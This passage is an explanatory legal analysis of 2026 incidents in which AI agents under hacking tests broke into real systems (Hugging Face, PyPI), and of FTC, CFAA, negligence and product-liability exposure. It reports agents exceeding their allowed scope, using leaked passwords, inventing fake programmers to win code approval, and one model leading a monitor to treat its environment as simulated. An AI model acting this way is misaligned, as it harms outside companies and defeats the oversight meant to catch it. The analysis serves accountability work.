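In all the hacking tests, the developer or tester had reduced or switched off the protections that normally block dangerous requests. This was reasonable, because a test with the protections on would partly measure the protections. But developers can monitor an agent without restricting it. OpenAI already had software that reads agents' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI later found that the current version of this software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls could make agents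 over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the test.

Anthropic similarly found that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents in its own tests. These are the companies' judgements of their own products. Anthropic also found that one of its newer monitors would have missed Mythos 5's PyPI attack, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that organisations invited to use Mythos 5 for defensive work received it without the filters built into Fable 5.

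Nobody could have predicted that an agent would invent several programmers to win approval for its code, but the general risk was much easier to see. Researchers have known for at least a decade that AI systems find unintended ways to score well. OpenAI illustrated its report with an old example, a program that kept collecting targets in a boat-racing game instead of finishing the race. Gan, an expert quoted in Chan's report for the Associated Press, said that "we should not be surprised" when an AI model left to choose its own methods goes beyond what people intended.

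OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told a conference in July that engineers do not always know everything their models can do (Cirrone, 2026, *OpenAI co-founder warns AI models are becoming harder to control*). This may explain why a developer failed to predict a particular attack. It is also a reason to contain a model more tightly until the developer knows what it can do.

Such incidents also became easier to foresee over the summer. Before July, a developer could more plausibly have said that it did not expect a test to affect real companies. By August, when Claude agents sent 19 of the 20 visa applications, Anthropic had already announced three break-ins by its own agents, so it had less excuse for being surprised that agents under test could reach a real website. How much that would matter in court depends on liability law.

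OpenAI went public one day after it linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, and AISI did so a week after its first alert. The longest delay was at Anthropic, where evidence of the January break-in was in the company's records for about seven months before anyone there noticed it. A reporting deadline that started at discovery would not have revealed it any sooner.

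## Whether the FTC can penalise a lab or stop a model's release

Clayton told CNBC that the FTC could prevent the release of models. It could do so in an unusual case, if it persuaded a federal judge that a particular release would break consumer protection law. But labs do not need the FTC's permission to release a model, and the agency usually cannot fine a company for a first offence.

### Deception and unfairness

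Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. It covers most industries, so the FTC can use it against an AI lab even though the wording is much older than AI.

The FTC set out its test for deception in 1983. A company's statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

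If a lab advertised that it monitors every agent during testing, but its staff had left the monitoring off, the FTC would have a fairly ordinary case, provided the claim helped to sell the product. A slogan about taking safety seriously is much harder to prove false. A pledge to pause work on a dangerous model is in between. Breaking it is not automatically deceptive, because companies may change their plans, but advertising it after dropping it probably would be. The test therefore gives labs a reason to promise less, since a lab that says nothing specific about safety is unlikely to fail it.

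A practice can be unfair even if no one made a false statement. Under a test that Congress added to the Act in 1994, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. This test fits break-ins by AI agents better than deception does. Claude downloaded people's data from a company it had mistaken for a practice target, and those people could not have avoided the injury by reading Anthropic's safety promises.

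The FTC would have more trouble showing substantial injury. A small harm to many people can qualify, but the known break-ins mostly hurt companies, and there is little public evidence of losses to individuals. A lab would also argue that hacking tests benefit everyone by revealing what a model can do. The FTC could reply that the missing safeguard was the unfair practice, and that running the test safely would have kept the benefit. OpenAI, for instance, could have run its existing monitoring software on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

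Courts have accepted a similar argument about computer security. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the FTC pursue the hotel company Wyndham for unfairness after hackers stole its guests' payment details. Wyndham was a victim of the hackers, but the FTC could still sue it for failing to protect its customers. A lab whose own agent did the hacking would be in a weaker position than Wyndham.

Ferguson has been more cautious about blaming a toolmaker for what its customers do. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented from a case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake product reviews. He objected to treating the tool as illegal just because someone might use it for fraud. The FTC cancelled the Rytr order in December 2025, when he was chairman. He could still pursue a lab whose agent broke into a system without a customer telling it to. But it would be awkward for him to argue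 that a model is unlawful merely because criminals could misuse it.

### From a subpoena to an order

An FTC investigation can start with a civil investigative demand, a type of subpoena for a company's documents, written answers or testimony. The FTC can issue one without accusing the company of wrongdoing. The company can ask the commissioners to narrow or cancel the demand, and if it still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce it.

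The agency's staff then recommend whether to bring a case, and the commissioners vote. They can issue a complaint only if they have "reason to believe" that the company has broken the law. Many investigations end before that point. In July 2023, the FTC sent OpenAI a 20-page demand for information about false statements ChatGPT had made about people and about a leak of user data. More than two years later, it had announced no case.

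Companies often settle by accepting a consent order, which usually lasts 20 years. A company that fights can face a trial before an administrative judge at the FTC. The commissioners then decide the case, and the company can appeal to a federal court, a process that can take years. The FTC can also ask a federal court directly for an injunction, an order to stop doing something.

| Stage | What the lab faces | Possible effect on a release |
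|---|---|---|
| Civil subpoena | Demands for documents and testimony | None, unless the lab chooses to wait |
| Temporary injunction | A judge's order while the case continues | Could stop a release within days or weeks |
| Consent order | Terms the lab has accepted | Could require checks before each release |
| Final order after a trial | A ban on the unlawful practice | Could restrict releases, but perhaps years later |
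| Breach of an order | Fines that can grow daily | Makes it expensive to ignore earlier restrictions |

Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) relays an ABC News report that FTC investigations can lead to civil penalties. The FTC generally responds to a first violation of Section 5 with an order, and the company usually faces fines only if it disobeys. In 2025 the maximum was $53,088 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation can count separately. Facebook paid no fine when it settled a privacy case in 2012, then paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating that settlement.

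The FTC can, however, seek penalties for a first offence if a company knowingly breaks one of its specific rules, such as the one on children's online privacy, or knowingly does something the agency has already found unlawful in a contested case. No such rule covers AI agents that break into computers.

The FTC also has difficulty getting money back for victims. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the provision the agency uses to seek injunctions does not let courts order refunds. The agency can still seek refunds through a slower process, after an administrative order, if the company's conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

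### When a court could delay a model

The FTC can ask for an injunction when it has reason to believe that a company is breaking the law or "is about to". The judge considers how likely the agency is to win and whether stopping the company would serve the public. If the FTC wants the injunction only while it pursues its own administrative case, it must file that case within 20 days or the injunction lapses.

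The words "about to" let the FTC act before a release, but they also limit the evidence it can rely on. A federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled in 2019 that the FTC had to show a current or imminent violation, not just past misconduct. Other courts may accept a strong likelihood that the company will repeat the misconduct. Under either standard, the break-ins of July 2026 would not by themselves justify blocking a different model months later. The FTC would need evidence about that model, such as internal records showing that it still attacked outside systems during ordinary work and that the lab planned to sell it anyway.

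A deception case would rarely keep a model off the market. The natural remedy for a false safety claim is to make the lab withdraw the claim, and the lab could then release the same model with honest advertising. To stop the release, the FTC would probably have to argue unfairness and prove that the release was likely to cause serious harm.

A consent order could do more, because a company can accept terms that the FTC could not impose on an entire industry. Facebook's 2019 settlement required it to carry out a privacy review before introducing a new product. In 2023 the FTC proposed barring Facebook's parent company, Meta, from launching new products until an outside assessor confirmed that its privacy programme met the order's requirements. Similar terms for a lab would come close to what Clayton described. But Meta was already under an order, which the FTC accused it of violating. Neither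 OpenAI nor Anthropic has agreed to such terms.

A drug company cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration accepts its evidence that the medicine is safe and effective. The FTC has no such approval power over AI models. A lab can release a model without telling the FTC, and if the agency objects, it has to prove its case. Congress has also not told the FTC how safe a model must be.

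Blocking releases would not have prevented most of the break-ins, because they happened during tests. To reduce that danger, an order would have to cover how a lab tests its models, for example by requiring it to cut off internet access or watch its agents in real time. The FTC could seek such terms in an unfairness case, and they would probably do more good than delaying a model's release.

### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

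The FTC opened its investigation in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). AI company chiefs had signed the accord a day earlier, according to Ruberry's *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (2026). The White House was relying on voluntary promises while one of its agencies investigated whether the same companies had broken the law.

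Two days before the confirmation, Ferguson warned that the humans who operate "rogue" AI are accountable for it, not the tools, as Bolt (2026) reported in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*. His position fits the law he enforces, because the FTC does not have to prove intent. A lab therefore could not defend itself simply by saying that the agent had made its own decision.

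It is less clear who counts as the operator. OpenAI both built and ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so blaming it is straightforward. In the British test, Anthropic built Mythos 5 but AISI ran it. AISI is part of a foreign government and outside the FTC's reach.

On Wednesday 14 October the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each was more than 50 pages long, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The agency asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, which could support an unfairness case. It also asked for marketing materials and privacy policies, which it would need to show deception. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas the next day, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026). Clayton made his claim on CNBC on the morning of 16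 October, when the agency had only begun to collect documents.

The FTC also planned to request information from METR, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the CBS report. METR might have useful evidence that it left out of its public report on the Hugging Face break-in. A request to METR would not mean that the FTC suspected it of wrongdoing.

OpenAI said it would "engage constructively with the FTC" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). Anthropic's best-documented response is a warning in its investor filing that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design. A subpoena cannot require a design change, so one would have to come from a settlement, a court order or Anthropic's own decision.

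The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on 26 October, the day the company pitched to investors. An FTC spokesperson told Curi that people at other AI companies had also received demands, but did not name the companies (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Testimony could help the FTC compare what executives knew about an incident with what they told customers at the time.

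The demands for testimony were the latest publicly reported step as of early December. On the day the FTC sent its subpoenas, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI over a different issue, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

### How Washington has already held models back

The government had restricted frontier models months before the FTC sent its subpoenas. In the spring of 2026, the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos. It was worried about the model's hacking ability and whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve more customers as well as the government. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* argued that the White House had no specific authority to block a model and that Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request. It quoted Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on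 AI, who called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

In June the Commerce Department imposed legally binding export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and on Fable, the version of Mythos built for wider sale, after someone found a "jailbreak", a way past a model's safeguards, for Fable. *At the heart of Anthropic's clashes with the U.S. government* (Kahn, 2026) reports that this forced Anthropic to disable Mythos for all users for two weeks. Export controls can cover foreigners inside the United States as well as those abroad, which may be why Anthropic could not keep serving American customers.

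More than 100 independent security experts asked the government to lift the controls. They argued that other models already offered what the jailbreak exposed, and that defenders needed to be able to search code for flaws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had reportedly declined to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and Bessent, the Treasury secretary, told him this was a bad decision. The department relaxed the controls on Mythos on 26 June and lifted those on Fable four days later, after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards.

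OpenAI, by contrast, announced on 26 June that it was withholding the wide release of GPT-5.6 because the government had asked it to. Kahn did not report any legal order behind the request. OpenAI had just seen from the Mythos episode how a refusal might hurt it, so its decision was voluntary only in a limited sense.

Export controls are a much stronger tool than the FTC Act for stopping a model quickly. The Commerce Department can impose them without first convincing a judge, and the export control law exempts the department's decisions from much of the usual court review of agency action. But Congress wrote that law to protect national security and foreign policy interests, so it is a poor fit for a model that might harm American consumers without giving foreigners a dangerous capability.

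A lab can also keep testing a model while its release is held back. In July, weeks after OpenAI delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the break-in at Hugging Face.

The Commerce Department also reviews models with the labs' consent, through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give the centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release. Its staff test for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, then tell the lab what they find. In 2025 they found flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of computers the agent was using, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

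That case shows that a review can make a product safer without a legal threat, but it worked because OpenAI wanted to fix the problem. CAISI cannot stop a lab that disagrees with its findings or wants to release a model before testing is finished, although other officials could respond with a request or export controls. In the spring of 2026, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would, among other things, give the centre a formal basis in law.

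### Ferguson's two jobs

Ferguson helps lead the Force and runs the FTC, which is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. He can tell the other leaders what the FTC can enforce, and they can alert him to incidents his staff might miss.

Ferguson's two jobs could also damage a case against a lab. In 1970 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order against a chain of finishing schools because the agency's chairman had given a speech that seemed to prejudge the matter. If the FTC tried a lab in its own administrative system, Ferguson might sit as one of the judges. His general statement that people must answer for rogue AI probably wouldn't count as prejudging a case. The Force's response to Anthropic's visa applications is riskier, because it concerned one company's conduct, which Curi's report described with the word "fraudulent" in quotation marks. Suing in federal court would largely avoid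 the problem, since an independent judge would decide the facts.

### What the president can direct

Until 2026, a president could by law remove an FTC commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump ignored that limit in March 2025 when he fired the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three on 29 June 2026. The majority in *Trump v. Slaughter* held that the FTC exercises executive power and "must therefore be controlled by the Chief Executive".

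Trump can now tell Ferguson to open or drop a case against a lab, and replace him if he refuses. Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities* described the agency as now as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department. This control makes Clayton's promise of vigorous enforcement more believable as long as Trump wants such enforcement, but it also makes the promise easier to reverse. Lawyers at the firm Wiley wrote in Law360's *FTC's Changing Model Raises Questions About Its Mission* that greater presidential control makes enforcement more responsive to changes of administration.

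The ruling did not change the tests for deception and unfairness, and the president cannot order a judge to grant an injunction. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) noted that the Supreme Court has never questioned generally applicable procedures that Congress sets for agencies. Congress could add more of these procedures, such as requiring a supermajority of commissioners to approve an action, though a president might veto a law that weakened his control.

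Closer control may also give a lab a defence, because the Constitution forbids the government to use its powers to punish speech. In August 2025 a federal judge blocked an FTC demand for documents from Media Matters after finding that the agency had probably issued it to retaliate for the group's journalism. Anthropic has told investors to expect disproportionate government scrutiny, and it could cite hostile remarks as evidence of retaliation. Emil Michael, who now helps Ferguson lead the Force, called Amodei "a liar" with "a God-complex" during a dispute over a Pentagon contract.

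Anthropic would still struggle to prove retaliation. The FTC sent OpenAI a subpoena on the same day, although OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is the largest single donor to Trump's main political fundraising group. Anthropic had also disclosed several break-ins by its own models, which gave the agency an obvious reason to investigate.

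## Who is liable when an AI agent breaks into a computer

An FTC case might not compensate a company whose server an AI agent broke into. The company would usually have to sue to recover its costs, so Clayton's claim that developers are responsible depends on whether the company would win. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, mostly covers intentional break-ins. State law on negligence and defective products also covers accidents, but often excludes purely financial losses.

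### An invented example

Suppose a fictional AI lab called Halden is testing how well an agent can hack. It gives the agent internet access and tells it to break into a practice server. The agent finds a leaked password belonging to an employee of Pell, a fictional freight company. It logs in to Pell's server, which nobody told it to enter, and reads customer records without changing anything. Pell pays investigators $40,000 to find out what happened and secure the server.

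Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* says that Pell is the obvious plaintiff, but that its customers might also try to sue if the agent exposed their data. It also reports that Hugging Face's chief executive had no plans to sue OpenAI over its agents' break-in.

### The elements of a CFAA claim

The CFAA is a criminal law that also lets some victims sue. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Pell would have to prove that Halden intentionally accessed a "protected" computer without authorisation or by exceeding it, that Halden obtained information, and that the loss came to at least $5,000 within a year.

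The leading ruling on access by AI agents is *Amazon v. Perplexity*, issued on 4 August 2026 by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Perplexity's agent shopped on Amazon through its users' accounts, against Amazon's wishes. The court held that the agent was "a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). It was therefore the users who had accessed Amazon's computers, the court reasoned, and Amazon was unlikely to win its CFAA claim against Perplexity.

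That ruling does not protect Halden. Perplexity's agent worked through the user's own computer, and Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. According to Cooley, the court indicated that a direct connection, or more control by the AI company, could change the result. Halden had both, because it ran the agent itself on its own machines, and there was no customer who could be responsible instead.

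Halden also had no authorisation. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) says the Supreme Court looks at which parts of a system someone was entitled to access. Pell's server required a password, and Halden had no right to use the one its agent found. Pell would have a weaker claim if it had left the records on a public web page. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, an earlier case quoted in Spill's *AI Agents and the CFAA*, the Ninth Circuit suggested that access can be "without authorization" only if a computer generally requires permission, for example through a password.

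The other elements, apart from intent, are easy to prove. Almost any computer connected to the internet is a protected computer, and reading the records counts as obtaining information. The Act, in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030*, defines loss to include the reasonable cost of responding to a break-in, assessing the damage and restoring the system. Pell would miss the $5,000 threshold only if more than $35,000 of its bill were for something else, such as advertising to win back customers. A victim with smaller losses can still sue if, for example, the break-in injured someone or threatened public safety.

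### Why intent is the hard part

Pell would have to show that Halden "intentionally" accessed its server without authorisation. Congress replaced "knowingly" with that word in 1986, and the Senate committee behind the change wanted to punish deliberate intrusions rather than careless or mistaken ones. Halden's staff meant to run the agent but did not mean it to enter Pell's server, and they may never have heard of Pell.

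Courts look for intent in people. The agent may have written out a plan to use the leaked password, which looks a lot like intent, but if an agent is only a tool, its plans don't count as anyone's intent. John Hinderaker, one of the judges in the Perplexity case, asked at the hearing, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to a report on Stockopedia.

So the Perplexity ruling helps Pell prove access, because it makes Halden the party that accessed the server, but it makes intent harder to prove, because Pell must find it among Halden's staff. Three lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr wrote in early August that no court had decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes a break-in (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, *AI Gone Rogue*, 2026).

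The president cannot remove this element by executive order. Trump's Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. It mentions "employing AI agents" to take data that someone later uses unlawfully, but Halden did nothing with Pell's records.

### Recklessness

Cohen and colleagues argue that a lab could be liable if it switches off safeguards and leaves a capable hacking agent connected to outside networks. They rely on a CFAA offence that covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". A person is reckless if they consciously ignore a serious risk.

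But "recklessly" describes the damage, and the access must still be intentional. Damage means harm to the integrity or availability of data or a system, and Halden's agent only read the records. Pell probably could not prove either intentional access or damage. If the agent had deleted the records, Pell could show damage but would still have to prove intentional access.

The precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite do not close this gap. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across university, government and military computers. An appeals court upheld his conviction although he had not directed each step, but he had designed the program to get into other people's computers. In *Bowen v. Porsche*, a court in Georgia let a claim proceed after a remote software update caused unintended damage to a car. Porsche had at least chosen to send the update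 to that car, whereas nobody at Halden chose Pell.

The legal news site Above the Law also doubted that OpenAI's test was criminally reckless. It pointed out that labs routinely remove guardrails to measure what a model can do, and that OpenAI had tried to contain its agents. Halden has less of an excuse, because it gave its agent internet access.

Cohen and colleagues recommend that companies record their reasons for every decision to reduce safeguards, because they can use a documented risk assessment to defend themselves against an accusation of recklessness. But the record can also hurt the company. If Halden wrote in its assessment that the agent might attack outsiders, Pell's lawyers would quote it.

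Pell could not sue Halden under the CFAA merely for designing the agent carelessly, because the Act bars private suits over negligent software design.

### Earlier incidents

Evidence of earlier break-ins would help Pell more. Suppose the same agent had entered a stranger's server a month before, and Halden's managers then told staff not to look at its logs. Courts can treat such wilful blindness as knowledge. Under a 2011 Supreme Court ruling, *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a person is wilfully blind if they believe that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it. A merely inattentive lab would not meet that test. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) argues that ignored warnings or disabled controls could change the analysis even when nobody had anticipated a particular break-in.

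The number of tests might matter too. If each run had an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of a break-in, the chance of at least one in 500 runs would be over 99 per cent. A prosecutor could argue that a lab that knew those odds knew a break-in was practically certain, and criminal law often treats such knowledge much like intent. I expect courts to hesitate to accept that argument, because it would also imply that a large construction company that expects a few accidents over many years causes them intentionally.

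Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, sued OpenAI on 29 September over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group claims that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

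LASST sued under a California law that covers anyone who knowingly accesses a computer or causes it to be accessed. Causing access is a better description of what a lab does when it runs a test. The law also has no $5,000 minimum for private suits, but LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. Because OpenAI's agents did not attack LASST itself, the group must also show that the incident harmed it. LASST says it had to divert work and resources to respond.

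### What employees knew

Pell's best chance of proving intent may be through one of Halden's employees. A company can be criminally liable for what its employees do in the course of their work, but this "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees", according to Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*.

Suppose a Halden engineer noticed the agent inside Pell's server and let it keep reading. A court could find that she intended the access from then on, and attribute her intent to Halden. She would not have to know that she was breaking the law. For most ordinary crimes, according to Just Security, a defendant only has to know the facts that make the conduct criminal.

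Liability is harder to establish when knowledge is scattered among employees. One engineer might know that the agent was online and another that it had found a password, without either realising what it was about to do. Courts have sometimes combined what different employees knew, but they are much less willing to piece together an intention that no single employee had. At OpenAI, the leaders who handled an earlier problem with the agents did not know about the agents' message board.

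### Negligence

Pell could win a negligence suit without proving intent, but it would have to show that Halden owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a loss that the law compensates.

People who create a risk generally owe a duty to those they could foreseeably harm. After the break-ins of July 2026, Halden could hardly argue that harm to an unrelated freight company was unforeseeable. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, calls even the July attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable".

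To decide whether Halden was careless, a court might compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent, as Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. If Halden could have removed a 10 per cent chance of a $40,000 loss by spending $2,000 to limit the agent to a list of approved addresses, it should have done so, because the expected saving of $4,000 exceeds the cost. Real probabilities are much harder to estimate, and Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) notes that there are few settled norms for reasonable AI safety practice.

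Under AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, Halden could not contest causation in a civil case by arguing that the agent made its own decision. It could still argue that others share the blame. If a jury held Pell 25 per cent responsible for leaving a leaked password in use, Pell's award could fall to $30,000.

Pell might not have to explain how the model reached its decision. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that fact alone. A court might similarly infer fault if an agent logs in to a stranger's server.

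The biggest obstacle may be the kind of loss. Negligence law usually compensates injury to people and damage to property, but in many states it does not compensate strangers for purely financial losses. California's Supreme Court applied that rule in 2019 when it barred businesses near a gas leak from recovering lost income. Halden would point out that nobody was hurt and that Pell's server still works. Pell would reply that, unlike those businesses, it was paying to deal with an intrusion into its own property.

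A claim for trespass to the server has a similar weakness. The same court ruled in 2003 that unwanted use of a computer system is trespass only if it damages the system or impairs how it works. Pell therefore has a good case that Halden was careless, but it is less certain that Halden must pay the $40,000.

### California's case against OpenAI

A state can avoid some of these problems because it does not have to recover one victim's costs. California sued OpenAI on 16 November for misleading people about its testing and for creating a public nuisance, which broadly means interfering unreasonably with the public's rights. Neither claim requires proof that anyone at OpenAI meant to enter Hugging Face's servers.

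The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If that is true, OpenAI would find it hard to call the Hugging Face break-in a freak event, though the number alone does not show how serious the other cases were.

California wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the harm, give up its wrongful gains, and pay $2,500 per violation, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the fine would be $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. It could be far larger if the court instead counted a violation for every person OpenAI had misled.

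Making companies give up their gains might matter more. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes proposals by legal scholars to take away profits that AI companies make unjustly at other people's expense. It would be hard to work out how much OpenAI had gained from one badly contained test.

OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major lab faces. That may be a fair complaint about the state's choice of defendant, but it is a poor answer to a charge of unsafe testing, because a whole industry can be careless.

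### Whether an agent is a defective product

The seller of a defective product can be liable for the harm it causes even without proof of carelessness in the usual sense. Pell might argue that the agent's design was defective because it had no check against using other people's passwords. Pell would probably have to show that a safer design was practical.

Courts developed product liability for physical goods, and they disagree about how far it covers software. Halden's simpler defence is that product liability applies mainly to companies that put products on the market, and Halden was still testing its agent. The limit on purely financial losses would also be a problem for Pell, so a product claim adds little to its negligence case.

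A new EU directive, due to apply from 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. It lets individuals, but not companies, claim for harms such as injury, damaged property and lost personal data, so Pell still could not use it to recover its $40,000.

### Lawsuits over chatbots and suicide

The CNBC hosts also raised with Clayton the lawsuits that blame chatbots for suicides. These suits also rely on negligence and product liability, but they concern deaths and injuries, so the limit on claims for financial losses does not block them. Causation is harder to prove because courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, which can break the causal link between a defendant's carelessness and the death.

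The best-known ruling came in a suit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died in 2024 after long conversations with a chatbot made by Character.AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge was willing to treat the app as a product for claims about its design, rather than about the ideas expressed in the conversations. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families. The settlement creates no precedent, and the 2025 ruling may persuade other judges but does not bind them.

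Many more cases have followed, and by August 2026 OpenAI faced a dozen suits over deaths, mental distress and other harms, Axios reported. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers one by a mother who blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. On 16 October, the day Clayton was on CNBC, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more negligence suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

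Eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI two days earlier. They filed separately, but large parts of their complaints were identical, and many of the claims were similar to those Meta had settled in August (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The parents of a 13-year-old girl are suing Google for product liability, saying that its Gemini model, on her school-issued laptop, encouraged a suicide plot (Law360, *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*).

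OpenAI's defence in another case shows how such claims could fail. A woman has sued the company over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which she alleges ChatGPT encouraged. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Halden could not blame the unforeseen plans of a customer or a criminal, because its own agent entered Pell's server during a test Halden was running.

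### When someone else runs the agent

Responsibility is harder to assign when the company that developed the model did not run the agent. A deployer may have built the agent into a service, and a user may have given it the task. The table shows who would probably be responsible for the break-in at Pell in three versions of the example.

| Who runs the agent | Developer (Halden) | Deployer or cloud host | User |
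|---|---|---|---|
| Halden, in a test | Most of the responsibility | None, unless another company ran part of the test | None |
| A customer, through an online service | Some, if the agent was unsafe in ordinary use | Some, if it gave the agent too much access or ignored alerts | Most, if the user ordered the break-in |
| Someone who downloaded the model's weights | Little, unless Halden's decision to release them was careless | Some, if a host ignored warnings | Most, if Pell can find the user |

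If an importer tells Halden's agent to break into Pell's server, the importer has the intent that was missing from Halden's test, and the developer generally has none. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) reaches this conclusion about users who order crimes.

Liability is harder to assign when the user's instructions are vague. Axios reported that a man in Australia asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and it allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. If the importer only asked for Pell's prices, then under the Perplexity ruling it might be the party that accessed the server, but it would not have intended to break in. Halden might not have accessed the server at all. In that case, Pell could have no CFAA claim against either the importer or Halden. Alston & Bird expects courts to consider whether the break-in was a foreseeable result of the user's instructions.

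Under a long-standing rule of agency law, someone who knowingly accepts the benefits of an unauthorised act may count as having authorised it, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II*. The importer would therefore be at greater risk of liability if it later found out where the price list came from and used it anyway. It is uncertain how far courts will apply this rule to software.

Halden might still be liable in this version. If Halden knew that its agent often used passwords found online and sold the agent without a warning, Pell could sue Halden for negligence. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a judge let job applicants sue for discrimination against the company that supplied AI screening tools to employers, on the theory that it was acting as the employers' legal agent. That case concerned hiring, but it shows that a supplier cannot always leave liability to its customers.

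Pell could sue several companies at once, and they could then sue one another. A contract might require the importer to cover Halden's losses, but Pell never signed it and could still sue Halden. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman warned that the Perplexity ruling doesn't define when a provider becomes the legally relevant actor. He expects inconsistent rulings and high defence costs.

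If Halden had published the model's weights, it could no longer monitor the agent, block a user or withdraw the model. Someone might also have retrained the model to remove its refusals, and Halden would blame that change for the break-in. Pell would have to argue that releasing the weights was careless, perhaps because Halden's tests had shown that the safeguards were easy to remove. Pell would have a stronger case against the person who ran the agent, but that person may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay.

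### Proposals for clearer rules

Under **strict liability**, Halden would owe Pell the $40,000 whether or not it had been careful. American courts already apply this rule to some unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting, and the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that they extend it to advanced AI. The best argument for it is that Halden chooses how many tests to run and knows most about the danger, while Pell has no say. Under negligence law, Pell has to pay for any accident that reasonable precautions would not have prevented.

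The best argument against strict liability is that it could discourage useful work, including tests that show what a model can do before its release. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts that consider AI socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law. This argument is weaker for hacking tests than for AI in general. Halden could have run most of its test without connecting the agent to Pell or anyone else, so a rule limited to tests that reach outside computers would discourage much less useful work.

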